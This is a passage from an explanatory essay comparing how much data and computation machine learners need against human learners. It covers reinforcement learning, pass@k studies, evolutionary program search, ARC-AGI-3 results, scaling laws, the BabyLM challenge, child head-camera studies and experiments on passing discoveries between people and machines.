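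Epoch AI also disputed the idea that long answers are a lasting burden. A model from April 2025 used 43 million output tokens to score about 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, while a model from December 2025 used 5 million. The newer model has a higher price per token, so the total cost fell only about threefold in those eight months. Epoch AI roughly estimates that such costs generally fall five- to tenfold a year.

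Ord's argument about the budget is therefore stronger than his estimate of the slope. Once reinforcement learning takes up half of the total budget, further tenfold increases are expensive regardless of how much they improve the model. The size of that improvement depends on methods and tasks that have changed since o3, and no company has published the curves needed to measure it.

### New strategies or old ones

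A model that passes a test after training may have learned a new strategy, or it may have become more likely to use one it already had. Yang Yue and colleagues tried to tell these apart in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025). They measured pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. For a problem with pass rate p, it equals 1 − (1 − p)^k.

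Suppose a test has two problems. The original model solves the first in 10% of attempts and the second in 1%. After training, it solves the first in 80% of attempts and never solves the second. With one attempt per problem, the trained model scores 40% and the original 5.5%. With 500 attempts per problem, the trained model scores 50% and the original more than 99%.

Yue and colleagues found this pattern in several families of models, on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models did better when k was small, but the original models overtook them when k was large. The original models also gave a reasonable probability to the chains of reasoning that the trained ones produced. Yue and colleagues concluded that the training methods of the time drew out existing abilities rather than creating new ones.

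Lucky guessing could explain this result on AIME, where answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a thousand random guesses would include the right one about 63% of the time. But programming tasks show the same pattern, and a random guess at a program almost never passes its tests.

The phrase "already had" raises a deeper difficulty. A language model gives some probability to every possible text, including the proof of every provable theorem, so in a trivial sense it already has every strategy. This universality in principle does not settle whether training discovered a strategy. That depends on how many attempts the model would have needed beforehand to produce it. Sampling 1,000 times can reveal strategies with a probability of about 1 in 1,000, and raising one of those to near certainty takes about 10 bits of selection. If a strategy has a probability of 1 in 10^30, nobody will ever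 find it by sampling, so training that makes it common has in practice discovered it.

Later experiments found cases that look like discovery in this sense. In *ProRL* (2025), Mingjie Liu and colleagues at Nvidia trained a small model on a wide mixture of tasks for more than 2,000 steps, much longer than was usual. The trained model reliably solved some logic puzzles that the original model failed however often they sampled it. The gains were largest on tasks where the original was weakest. Yiyou Sun and colleagues (2025) chose families of programming problems that their starting model never solved. When they rewarded only full success, the model had nothing to learn from, as the entropy formula predicts. When they first gave partial credit for each test a program passed, the model had hardly any full successes for a long time, then improved abruptly to near-perfect scores.

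These results are compatible with those of Yue and colleagues. Short training without partial credit can only strengthen behavior that already succeeds occasionally. Longer training and partial credit let a learner build on intermediate successes, much as natural selection builds on partial improvements. Self-play also lets a learner build this way. The standard example of a machine finding a strategy that people had overlooked is AlphaGo's 37th move in its second game against Lee Sedol. AlphaGo calculated that a human player would choose that move about once in 10,000 times.

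In 2026, companies began to report solutions to open research problems. OpenAI states in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) that its GPT-5.6 Sol model proved the cycle double cover conjecture, a question about networks that had been open since the 1970s. If such proofs hold up, they are new discoveries. People outside the company still can't tell how much of the ability came from reinforcement learning, because they can't sample the model as it was before that stage.

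### Evolutionary program search

A search can also produce something new without changing a model's weights. In evolutionary program search, a language model takes the place of random mutation. The model rewrites part of a program, another program runs and scores the result, and the best versions go back to the model to be rewritten again.

DeepMind's FunSearch (2023) used this method on the cap set problem, which asks for the largest set of points in a certain grid with no three in a line. In eight dimensions, it found a set of 512 points after about a million samples from the model. The previous record was 496. AlphaEvolve, announced by DeepMind in May 2025, uses stronger models and edits whole files instead of a single function. DeepMind reports that thousands of samples are enough where FunSearch used millions. AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 complex matrices with 48 multiplications,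 one fewer than a method from 1969. Later in 2025, the Japanese company Sakana AI reported that its ShinkaEvolve had set a record for packing 26 circles into a square after 150 samples.

Most of the information in these programs can't have come from the search. Picking the best of a million independent candidates provides about 20 bits of information, and picking the best of 150 provides about seven. Repeated rounds add more, because each builds on the last, but a twenty-line program is several thousand bits long. The rest comes from the language model's pre-training, the starting program, and the people who wrote the scoring program. Counting candidates also leaves out large differences in computation, since evaluating one may take a fraction of a second or, with AlphaEvolve, several hours on many chips.

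*Learning to Discover at Test Time* (2026), by Mert Yuksekgonul and colleagues, combines this kind of search with reinforcement learning. They kept training an open model on a single problem while it searched for a solution. Each problem took about 25,600 attempts and cost a few hundred dollars. The method improved on the best known results for several problems, including one that the mathematician Paul Erdős posed. The same model did worse when it made the same number of attempts without training, which is fairly direct evidence that the training itself helps to find new solutions. All of these problems have a score that a computer can calculate and that improves in small steps.

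### The cost of an unfamiliar game

The learners counted so far made thousands or millions of attempts at a task. The benchmark *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) measures how many actions a system needs to master a game it has never seen. Chollet and his colleagues at the ARC Prize Foundation built 135 small turn-based games on a grid of 64 × 64 coloured cells. The player can press a few keys or click on a cell, but gets no instructions and has to work out even the goal.

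Blind trial and error rarely succeeds in these games. The designers accepted a level only if random play would solve it no more than once in 10,000 tries, with some leeway for the easy first level. People typically need far fewer actions. In one game, they need fewer than five for the first level and about 50 for the sixth. They can do this because they learn from what they see as well as from whether they win. A grid of 4,096 cells in 16 colours can hold up to 16,384 bits, while a win or a loss provides one bit.

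A model's score on each level is the human number of actions divided by the model's, squared. A model that takes ten times as many actions as a person scores 1%. Later levels carry more weight. Only actions that affect the game are counted, so a model can reason for any length of time between moves without lowering its score.

The human figure is the median among people who completed the level. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*, which tested 458 members of the public, explains that the foundation originally used the second-best of about ten players but changed this because a single lucky run could set the standard. The claim that people can solve 100% of the games means that at least two people solved each one. On the 25 public games, 145 of 342 attempts (42%) succeeded. Because the human figure excludes everyone who got stuck, it is a more demanding standard than a typical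 person's performance.

When the benchmark appeared in March 2026, the best model scored 0.37%, or 0.50% after the change of baseline (The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*). In July, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2%, up from the previous record of 7.8% (The Decoder). OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on 3 September under the foundation's Standard setup, in which a model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep (ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*). With an adapter that also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long histories, it scored 99.9%. Much of the press compared that figure with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, but Sol had run without the adapter (TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*). The like-for-like rise is from 7.8% to 62.7%. Both of Astra's scores still stood in late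 October, when EconoTimes (2026) compared them.

The score depends on both how many levels a model completes and how many actions it takes, so a rise from 0.5% to 62.7% does not mean that models learn 125 times as efficiently. The foundation stops a run after five times the human number of actions, so any completed level earns at least 4%. A model averaging 0.5% therefore completed at most about an eighth of the levels, by weight. A score of 62.7% could come from matching people on about 63% of the levels, or from completing all of them with 26% more actions than people take. Either would be a very large change in six months. With the adapter, Astra took fewer actions than the human median on 96% of the levels it completed and 51.7% fewer on average, according to R&D World.

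People still cost less money per game. The Standard run cost about $26,000 for 55 games, or $475 a game. The foundation paid its testers about $130 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for each game they solved. If a session had room for four 20-minute games, each attempt cost roughly $35 in fees.

None of these figures includes what either kind of player had already learned or inherited. The designers tried to limit this advantage by restricting the games to ideas that people acquire very early, such as that objects persist and that some of them pursue goals. But they warn that a company could generate millions of similar games and train a model on them, so that the learning would happen before the test and not be counted. They believe this happened, intentionally or not, with the two earlier ARC-AGI tests. When they gave Google's Gemini 3 such a puzzle, it used the tests' standard numbering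 of colours in its reasoning, although nobody had told it what the numbering was.

### Whether the gains are narrow

Based on his estimates of information, Ord expects reinforcement learning to produce deep skill in the areas companies train on and fewer unplanned gains elsewhere. He cites DeepMind's early game-playing systems as a precedent. Training on one Atari video game usually made a system worse at learning another, and a program that was superhuman at Go could not play noughts and crosses against a child. Pre-training, by contrast, covered thousands of subjects that nobody had chosen, so progress on one test tended to come with progress on many others.

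Claude Opus 5 partly fits the forecast. Anthropic developed it after the format of ARC-AGI-3 was public. Its improvement over its predecessor, Opus 4.8, was much smaller on Witness, a private set of interactive puzzle games by Guanghan Ning, than on ARC-AGI-3, The Decoder reports. It wrote out the hidden rules of one familiar kind of puzzle before its first move, but scored below Opus 4.8 on a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning considers these results consistent with training on similar games, though he can't tell from the test what data Anthropic used.

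Results from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, released in late 2026, suggest the opposite. The model scored 64.9% on RoboDojo, which tests control of a simulated two-armed robot, up from 27.6% for its predecessor, Fable 5.1, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*. It also beat most systems built specifically to control robots. Its score rose less, from 56.3% to 69.9%, on a test of programming, the kind of task companies train for most heavily. Zvi's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* quotes Anthropic as saying that the improvement extends to robotics tasks on which the model "has never explicitly been trained".

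If the company's description is right, that is the sort of unplanned gain Ord expected to become rarer. The word "explicitly" does not rule out training on related tasks such as reading camera images or writing control code, and Anthropic has not disclosed how much of the improvement came from reinforcement learning and how much from pre-training. Ord's forecast is only about reinforcement learning. A fair test would give copies of one pre-trained model increasing amounts of reinforcement learning in a few subjects, then measure them all on subjects left out of the training.

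## Measurements of learning from large datasets

In pre-training, a model has only one task, predicting the next token, but the skills it needs depend on the text. To continue "347 + 215 =" correctly, it has to add. To choose "are" over "is" after "the keys to the cabinet", it has to match the verb to "keys" rather than to the nearer noun. Predicting the last chapter of a detective story may require working out who committed the crime. Training adjusts the same weights on all of these texts, so it favours procedures that help in many of them.

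Catherine Olsson and colleagues described one such procedure inside transformers in 2022. Parts of the network called *induction heads* find an earlier occurrence of the current token and predict whatever came after it. If a story mentions "Mrs Dalby" and "Mrs" appears again, they raise the probability of "Dalby". More abstract versions of these heads probably contribute to *in-context learning*, the ability to pick up a new task from a few examples in the prompt without any change to the weights.

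### What a scaling law measures

A model's *loss* is its average surprise at the text. Each token contributes −ln p, where p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models of different sizes on different amounts of text and summarized their final losses in one formula:

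L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

L is the loss, N is the number of weights in the model, and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited weights and data, because no reader can predict text perfectly. A/N^a is the extra loss from limited weights, and B/D^b is the extra loss from limited data. The constants A and B set the size of these terms, and the exponents a and b set how fast they shrink as N and D grow.

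In *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues recovered 240 of the original results from the coloured dots on a published chart and refitted the formula.

| Fit | E | A | a | B | b |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues, as published | 1.69 | 406.4 | 0.34 | 410.7 | 0.28 |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 1.82 | 482.0 | 0.35 | 2,085.4 | 0.37 |

The original team confirmed that its fitting program had stopped before it reached the best fit. Rounding b from 0.2849 to 0.28 made the published version worse still.

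Halving the data term requires 2^(1/b) times as much data, or about 6.5 times as much if b is 0.37 and about 12 times if b is 0.28. Chinchilla, the model the formula is usually named after, had 70 billion weights and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. In the corrected fit, its data term is 0.075 out of a total loss of 1.97. Halving that term would take about 9 trillion tokens and lower the total loss by less than 2%. Training takes roughly 6 × N × D FLOP, so halving both the data term and the model-size term would take about 50 times the computation.

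The formula also shows how to divide a fixed amount of computation between weights and data. Earlier work had recommended using most of any extra computation to train larger models. Hoffmann and colleagues found that weights and tokens should grow in equal proportion, at about 20 tokens per weight. Training Chinchilla took as much computation as training Gopher, a DeepMind model with four times the weights and about a quarter of the data, and Chinchilla outperformed it on a wide range of tests.

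*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses that the ratio of 20 tokens per weight is optimal only for reducing training loss on a fixed budget. Companies also pay each time somebody uses a model, so they now often train smaller models for much longer than this ratio suggests.

According to *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026), the formula predicts the loss of large runs poorly from small ones, and the errors grow with the difference in computation. *Skaling* (2026) proposes a form in which the effects of model size and data depend on each other. When fitted to all of one collection of runs, both formulas extrapolated about equally well, but when fitted to a sparser set, the older formula's error was about six times larger. The exponents also vary with the text and the training method, so b = 0.37 is specific to one kind of learner and one collection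 of text.

### Where falling loss predicts ability

Chinchilla had a lower loss than Gopher and also scored higher on tests. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, it answered 67.5% of the questions correctly, over seven percentage points more than Gopher. Average scores across many tests usually improve as loss falls.

Particular abilities are harder to predict than overall loss, because loss averages over every token and most tokens have little to do with any one skill. Suppose a skill matters for one token in a thousand, and on those tokens a model goes from guessing among ten answers to always being right. Its loss falls by only 0.0023, about 0.1% of Chinchilla's total loss.

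Scores can also jump while loss falls smoothly. A model that gets each step of a ten-step problem right 80% of the time solves the whole problem 11% of the time, while one that gets each step right 95% of the time solves it 60% of the time. Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues argued in 2023 that many apparently sudden abilities result from this kind of all-or-nothing scoring. Larger models also do worse on some tasks, at least over some range of sizes, which researchers call *inverse scaling*.

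A model can reduce its loss without learning the skill that a text seems to teach. *Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a passage in which somebody moves a key from a drawer to a box. A model that only associates keys with drawers will predict many ordinary sentences correctly, but it will give the wrong answer when asked where the key is now.

### How much language a child hears

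In *Bridging the data gap between children and large language models*, the Stanford psychologist Michael Frank (2023) gives about a million words a month as a soft upper bound on what children hear. Children in places where adults speak to them little may hear about 100,000. At those rates, a child hears between 16 million and 160 million words by age 13. Including reading, Frank's upper estimate for a 20-year-old who reads two or three books a week is 400 million words.

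Alibaba trained its Qwen3 models, released in April 2025, on about 36 trillion tokens. At three quarters of a word per token, that is about 27 trillion words, or 170,000 to 1.7 million times as many as a 13-year-old has heard. Frank's heavy reader has encountered one seventy-thousandth of that total. Frank estimated the gap at three to five orders of magnitude, using models from 2020 to 2022.

The Max Planck Institute for Psycholinguistics' *Brains over Bots* states that a person who learned language at ChatGPT's rate would need 92,000 years. Someone who hears a million words a month would hear about 1.1 trillion words in that time, close to the number in Chinchilla's training set. Hearing Qwen3's training set at the same rate would take more than two million years.

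These ratios compare how much data learners receive, which doesn't show how much they need. Qwen3's training data covered 119 languages and dialects and included large amounts of computer code, mathematics and science, more than any 13-year-old knows. Frank adds that researchers tend to test children on simple tasks with plenty of help, but test models on complex reasoning. A better comparison would give both learners the same data and the same tests.

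### The BabyLM challenge

Since 2023, entrants in an annual competition called BabyLM have trained language models on at most 100 million words in the Strict track, or 10 million in Strict-Small. The organizers supply a collection in which more than a quarter of the words come from recorded conversations with children. Most of the rest come from children's books, film subtitles, other dialogue and an encyclopedia in simple English. Entrants may substitute other text within the word limit.

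*Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) explains that the rules became stricter that year because teams had been improving their scores by training models on the same text dozens or hundreds of times, which children don't do and small research groups can't afford. A Strict model may now be trained on at most a billion words in total, counting repetitions, and a Strict-Small model on at most 100 million.

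The tests mostly measure whether a model gives a higher probability to the right sentence than to a wrong one. BLiMP uses sentence pairs that differ in one point of grammar. Other tests cover everyday knowledge, keeping track of objects that people move between boxes, and question answering after some extra training.

The entries have done well on grammar. Some from 2025 scored close to a Llama model on BLiMP that has 70 billion weights and was trained on trillions of tokens. In May 2026, the best English BLiMP score on the new multilingual leaderboard was 80.75%, from a model trained on about 100 million words, according to *Right Tool, Right Job* (2026). Individual people agree with the test's answers about 89% of the time.

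Other abilities are much weaker, especially in models trained on 10 million words. Yang and colleagues compared ten leading Strict-Small models, including two of their own, on the public leaderboard of 8 September 2026.

| Test | Range of scores (%) | Score from guessing (%) |
|---|---|---|
| BLiMP (grammar) | 67.1 to 73.1 | 50 |
| Entity Tracking (where objects are after several moves) | 16.6 to 29.4 | about 20 |
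| GlobalPIQA (how to do everyday physical things) | 36.1 to 40.7 | 37.5 |

Their own model ranked first overall with 42.25 points, and the best outside entry scored 41.80. The overall score averages nine measures with different scales, so it can't be read as the share of English a model has learned.

Progress from year to year is also modest. *BabyLM's First Constructions* (2025) reports that the GPT-BERT design won both text tracks in 2024. The organizers retrained it under the stricter limits as a baseline for 2025, and it averaged 63.0 on the language tasks in the Strict track, compared with 58.4 for the best new entry. In Strict-Small, the winner beat the baseline 58.3 to 57.3.

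The largest remaining difference from children is flexibility. Frank points out that even a child who hears little language can learn the rules of a new board game at school. Charpentier and colleagues tried to replace some of the extra training in their tests with examples in a prompt, but found that models of this size could not reliably learn from them. Olsson's induction heads may explain why, since they formed only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens and a Strict model sees about 1.3 billion, including repetitions.

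Models trained on 100 million words also fall well short of children at recognizing when a speaker is being irrelevant or uninformative. They don't develop the way children do either. *Architecture- and data-constrained LLMs don't produce childlike language* reports a failed attempt to reproduce the mistakes children make while learning by limiting both the design of a GPT-2 model and its data.

Frank suggests that one reason children need so little language input is that they learn in conversation. BabyLM has tested this idea with dialogue and with larger models acting as teachers, but the results are poor so far. In *Dialogue Is Not Enough to Make a Communicative BabyLM* (2025), models that trained on dialogue and then practised conversation by reinforcement learning scored at most 56% on BLiMP, against 72% for the baseline, though they did somewhat better than the baseline at tracking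 objects. Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues (2026) report in *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* that no entry in the 2025 interaction track outperformed those in the Strict track. These experiments don't rule out the social explanation, because a parent who points at things and reacts to what a child wants teaches very differently from a program that scores stories.

### Counting what the senses take in

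LeCun objects to counting only words. He estimates that a four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and that some two million fibres in the optic nerves each carry about one byte a second. By that estimate, the child has received 1.15 × 10^14 bytes through its eyes. A language model trained on 36 trillion tokens, at four bytes each, has received about the same amount, 1.4 × 10^14 bytes.

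The result depends almost entirely on what counts as data. Successive moments of vision are nearly identical, so counting a compressed video stream of one megabit a second would reduce the child's total to 7 × 10^12 bytes. Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister estimated in 2024 that people act on only about ten bits a second, even in fast activities such as typing. At that rate, four years of waking life come to 72 megabytes. Ten bits a second and the optic nerve's capacity differ by a factor of more than a million, and both are poor estimates of how much a brain can learn from what it sees.

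Children who are blind from birth provide a more direct test. Many begin to talk somewhat later than sighted children, but they acquire full command of their language, including words for looking and seeing. Their success shows that children don't need 10^14 bytes of vision to learn a language from a hundred million words. It doesn't show that the senses are unimportant, because these children still have touch, hearing and other people.

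### Learning from a child's head camera

In 2024, Wai Keen Vong and colleagues at New York University tested how much a neural network could learn from one child's experience. A boy in Australia had worn a lightweight camera on his head for a couple of hours a week between the ages of 6 and 25 months. The researchers used 61 hours of the recordings, about 1% of his waking life in that period, with 37,500 transcribed utterances and about 600,000 video frames.

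Their network had one part for images and one for words. Training made the two parts give similar outputs for a frame and an utterance that occurred together, and different outputs for pairs that didn't. Someone may say "Look at the ball" while a ball, a carpet and a chair are all in view. But over many occasions, balls are in view when the word "ball" is said more often than carpets are.

The researchers then gave the network a word and four pictures from the boy's recordings. It chose the right picture 62% of the time, against 25% for guessing. CLIP, a model trained on 400 million captioned images from the internet, scored 67% on the same test. When the researchers shuffled the utterances so that they no longer matched the frames, the network's score fell almost to chance. The network scored only 35% on clean photographs of 64 kinds of object, including many that looked unlike anything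 in the boy's home.

Later experiments suggest that these results do not depend on one child or one network. Vong and Brenden Lake (2025) automatically transcribed over 500 hours of recordings from three children and found that networks could learn word meanings from each child's data. Emin Orhan and Lake (2024) trained networks on 200 hours of a single child's video without any words. On visual tests, the best did 70% as well, on average, as a strong model trained on ImageNet's photographs. BabyView, a newer collection by Bria Long and colleagues, began with 493 hours of sharper video from a larger group of children. Models improved as they saw more of it but still did worse than models trained on curated data, especially in vision.

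These experiments give LeCun's objection limited support. Video lets a network connect a few dozen common nouns to things, which text alone can't do, but none of the experiments shows that video reduces the number of words needed for grammar, conversation or reasoning. Chengxu Zhuang and colleagues (2024) came closest to testing this by training models on text with and without matching images. Images made word learning more efficient, but almost only when there was very little text, and richer text sometimes cancelled the benefit. Similarly, none of the BabyLM entries that used images outperformed the organizers' baselines. Current methods may be bad at using vision, and the frozen image data supplied by the organizers may also have held those entries back.

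Estimates of how much video a machine needs vary widely. In 2021, Orhan calculated that the methods of the time would need about a million years of natural visual experience to recognize objects as well as people do. In 2023, he let model size and image resolution increase along with the data, and the estimate fell to 2.3 years. Both figures are extrapolations far beyond his experiments, but the difference shows that an apparent shortage of data can be partly due to too little computation.

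### Innate structure

Frank's remaining explanation is that evolution prepares children's brains to learn. Infants may be born expecting objects to persist and people to have goals, or they may be born able to learn these things quickly. In either case, counting the words a child hears leaves out what evolution contributed to the child's abilities.

The human genome can hold at most 750 megabytes, while Qwen3's training text is about 190,000 times as large, so genes can't contain a substitute for the text. But a small amount of inherited information can still reduce the number of examples a child needs by excluding a great many candidate rules.

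In a 2025 study, Thomas McCoy and Thomas Griffiths gave a network such a head start by first training it on many small artificial languages, so that its starting weights favoured similar patterns. It could then learn a new artificial language from a handful of examples, while an ordinary network needed far more. But when they trained it on English that adults had spoken to children, the head start improved its predictions only slightly. A suitable prior can greatly reduce the data a network needs, but nobody has yet found one that does so for a whole human language.

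The head-camera networks learned to match words to objects without any built-in idea of either, so strong innate knowledge is not necessary for learning some common nouns. Children may still have such knowledge, and it may explain why they can often learn a word after hearing it only a few times.

### Learning more from the same text

Machines could also make up for limited data with more computation, most simply by reading the same text again. Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues found in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) that up to about four readings are nearly as useful as fresh text, after which the benefit fades. Their formula assumes that further repetition never does harm, but *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) points out that in practice a model eventually starts to memorize its text and gets worse at predicting other text.

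Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, looked for the best model one could train on 200 million tokens if computation were unlimited. They measured each improvement by how much more data a standard method would need to match it.

They first strengthened *weight decay*, which pulls every weight towards zero during training and so discourages memorization. The best setting was about 30 times the usual one. It allowed them to train a model with 1.4 billion weights, 140 times as many as the 20-to-1 rule gives, on eight passes through the text. This model performed as well as a standard one trained on 2.09 times the data.

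Their second change was to train several models separately and average their predictions, since each model picks up somewhat different patterns. Together, five models of 1.4 billion weights each matched a standard model trained on 3.75 times as much data. Extrapolating to an unlimited number of models of unlimited size raised the estimate to 5.17 times as much data.

Based on the paper's training settings, the single model took about 1.3 × 10^19 FLOP. If each of the five models was trained on the text 16 times, as the paper's general recipe prescribes, the five together took 1.3 × 10^20. Raising the value of the data from twice to less than four times therefore took ten times the computation. Training by the 20-to-1 rule on the same text would have taken only 1.2 × 10^16 FLOP, about 11,000 times less than the five models, but would have produced a much worse model.

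Kim and colleagues also trained a single small model on the original text mixed with text that a group of eight such models had written. It kept 83% of the group's advantage, so most of the extra computation is needed only during training. In another experiment, they trained copies of an existing Llama model further on mathematics. Eight copies trained on 4 billion tokens did slightly better than one trained on 73 billion, which they count as a 17.5-fold gain. Part of this gain came from better settings, because the single copy used settings from an earlier project. All the copies also began with Llama's pre-training.

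Changing the training task can also help. A *diffusion language model* learns to fill in words that the training program has hidden at random, so the blanks differ each time it reads the same text. Jinjie Ni and colleagues (2025) trained one with a billion weights on a billion tokens, repeated hundreds of times, and it scored over 33% on MMLU, where guessing scores 25%. A model of this type also had the best language score among the new Strict entries in BabyLM that year. *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers* (2026) explores running the same layers repeatedly, which adds computation without adding weights to fit.

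The gains continued in March 2026, when the research group Q Labs reported that an ensemble with 18 billion weights in total had learned as much from 100 million tokens as a standard model learns from a billion. A child could hear 100 million tokens of language.

### Whether the gap is closing

A model trained on a hundred million words, with up to ten passes through them, can come close to much larger models on BLiMP, a grammar benchmark. People score only about eight points higher.

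No model trained on a child's amount of language comes close to a child's general ability. Meanwhile, the most capable models are trained on increasingly large amounts of text, with Qwen3's training set 26 times the size of Chinchilla's. Part of that increase gave models knowledge that no child has, so it doesn't mean that the methods have become less efficient. But even if a tenfold gain in data efficiency carried over to models of Qwen3's size, the ratio of their training data to a child's would fall only from 170,000 to 17,000.

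It is uncertain whether the gain would hold on much larger datasets. Kim and colleagues tested their methods on up to 1.6 billion tokens, and they predict from fitted curves that the advantage will persist with more data. However, scaling their five-model recipe to 15 trillion tokens in the same proportions would take nearly 10^30 FLOP, more than 30,000 times the estimated training compute of GPT-4.

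Computation is much less of an obstacle at the scale of a child's experience. A brain performing 10^15 FLOP a second does about 4 × 10^23 FLOP in 13 years, roughly 3,000 times as much as the five models used. Choshen and colleagues left computation uncapped in BabyLM partly because entries probably use less of it than children do. Companies also have a growing reason to pursue such methods. Kim and colleagues cite estimates that the supply of web text grows by about 3% a year while the computation used for pre-training grows fourfold.

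## Experiments on passing discoveries on, with people and with machines

Historical records rarely show how many people tried and failed to find a new strategy before someone succeeded, or how many pupils then failed to learn it. Researchers can count both in a laboratory, because they set the problem and record every attempt.

### Sorting six pictures

Thompson, van Opheusden and colleagues (2022), in *Complex cognitive algorithms preserved by selective social learning in experimental populations*, gave 3,450 people an online puzzle. Six pictures have a hidden order. The player picks two at a time, and the program swaps them if they are the wrong way round. Players earn more for putting all six in order with fewer comparisons.

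Most players with a recognizable method used one of two algorithms that computer scientists already knew. One, *selection sort*, compares the first position with each of the other five, which brings the right picture to the front, then does the same for the second position, and so on. It always works and always takes 15 comparisons.

*Gnome sort* compares only neighbours. The player compares a picture with the one before it. If the two swap, the player compares the same picture with the one now before it, and continues until a pair doesn't swap. The player then returns to where that sweep began and starts on the next picture. This takes only five comparisons if the pictures start in order, and about 11 on average. No method that always succeeds can average fewer than 9.5, because there are 720 possible orders and each comparison gives at most one bit of information. But gnome sort is harder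 to describe and learn, since each step depends on the result of the last.

The experiment had 20 populations, each with 12 generations of 15 people. The first generation worked alone. Everyone in later generations could learn from up to three members of the previous generation, chosen from a random sample of eight. In half the populations, but not the others, learners could see how well each of the eight had scored.

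Of the 150 people who worked alone, 26 used selection sort and 20 used gnome sort. Selection sort spread at first in both kinds of population. It kept spreading in the populations where learners couldn't see scores, and dominated nine of those ten by the end. In the ten where learners could see scores, selection sort declined after the third generation and gnome sort came to dominate eight.

A simple calculation shows why seeing the scores matters so much. Suppose two people out of 15 use gnome sort. A learner who sees the scores of eight people chosen at random has an 80% chance of seeing at least one gnome sort user, and will probably pick that person. A learner who picks three people blindly has only a 37% chance of including one, and may then follow one of the other two. If about a third of those who watch a good sorter become good sorters, the population that sees scores gains about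 four new users in the next generation. The population that picks blindly gains at most two, barely enough to replace the original users.

That rate of a third comes from the experiment, in which 35% of those who learned from somebody with a score above 0.6 (on a scale up to 1) passed 0.6 themselves. It therefore took about 2.8 learners to produce one good copier, but 7.5 people working alone to produce one user of gnome sort. These rates measure slightly different things, because one counts high scores and the other counts use of a method, but together they suggest that copying reduced the human time per success by a factor of two to three.

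In a follow-up, Thompson and colleagues gave people working alone 52 attempts, as many as four generations would have between them. Even with this extra practice, they did worse than people who could choose whom to learn from, though better than people who learned from others whose scores they couldn't see.

### A discovery that almost nobody makes

The saving can be much larger when a discovery is rarer. Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues (2025), in *Experimental Evidence for the Propagation and Preservation of Machine Discoveries*, asked people to make ten moves through a network, where each move won or lost points. Players had to make at least three moves that each lost 50 points before they could reach moves worth 400. Those who avoided losses could earn up to 2,000 points, while those who accepted the early losses could earn up to 2,650.

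The experiment had 30 populations, each with five generations of eight players. In the 15 populations made up only of people, one participant out of 600 found the better strategy, and four others learned it from that person. In the other 15, three machine learners joined five people in the first generation. The machines trained by reinforcement learning for about five minutes on one graphics chip and made 20,000 attempts. A person in the first generation made six practice attempts in about the same time. The machines also began by avoiding losses, and found the better strategy only with more training.

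People in later generations chose a demonstrator by average score, without knowing which ones were machines. In the generation after the machines, 90% chose a machine. In all 15 populations, some people learned the strategy, and nine still had it at the end. In each generation, between 30% and 50% of the people described the strategy in writing, which they could hardly have done if they were only repeating moves.

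A typical session lasted 14 minutes, so one discovery per 600 people comes to about 140 hours of human time. If 40% of learners pick up the strategy, each successful copy takes about 35 minutes, or about 240 times less. This ratio is very uncertain because it rests on a single discovery, which would also fit a true rate of one in 150 or one in 10,000. The task also isn't typical. In pilot experiments, people either found simple strategies without help or couldn't learn complicated ones, so Brinkmann and colleagues chose a task between these extremes.

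Simulations of culture usually assume such ratios instead of measuring them. *Mutual benefits of social learning and algorithmic mediation for cumulative culture* (Czaplicka, Baumann and Rahwan, 2025) assumes that copying a skill takes five units of effort and trying to invent one takes ten. About half of the inventions are worthless, so a useful one takes about 20 units, or four times as much effort as a copy. The two experiments suggest that the ratio depends mostly on how rare the discovery is, so no single value fits every case.

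### When the gain fades

An earlier experiment with a similar puzzle had a less encouraging result. In *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* (Brinkmann, Gezerli and colleagues, 2022), players formed chains of eight, and each saw only the previous player's path through the network. In half the chains, an algorithm played second. Its designers made it readily explore paths that began with a large loss, which people tend to avoid, and tuned it to score about as well as a person overall.

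On networks where avoiding losses is a mistake, the first person after the algorithm scored about 31 points more than people in the all-human chains. The second person scored about 13 points more, a difference small enough to be chance, and later players showed no gain. Players copied the algorithm's moves less often than human moves with the same score, even though nobody told them which were which. They also avoided copying other people's paths when these contained large losses.

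The choice of teacher may help explain why the two experiments had different results, since players in the chains had no choice. A simulation in the later paper supports this, because simulated learners who copied a random predecessor lost the machines' discovery. But the experiments also differed in other ways. In the later one, the machines had a clearly superior strategy that worked on every network, and learners watched it four times. Players in the chains had 15 seconds to enter a path on one particular network. The sorting experiment is better evidence that choice matters, because Thompson and colleagues varied only whether learners could see the scores.

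### Copying without understanding

People can also improve a technology without learning why it works. In Lille, Maxime Derex and three colleagues asked students to speed up a wheel that rolled down a one-metre track. The wheel had four spokes, each with a weight that could slide to any of 12 positions. Students worked in chains of five. Each student had five attempts and saw the previous student's last two wheels and their speeds. The average descent time fell from about 29 seconds on the first student's last attempt to about 25 on the fifth's. The best possible time was about 23 seconds. But the fifth students were no better than the first at predicting which of two wheels would be faster, and both did about as well as guessing.

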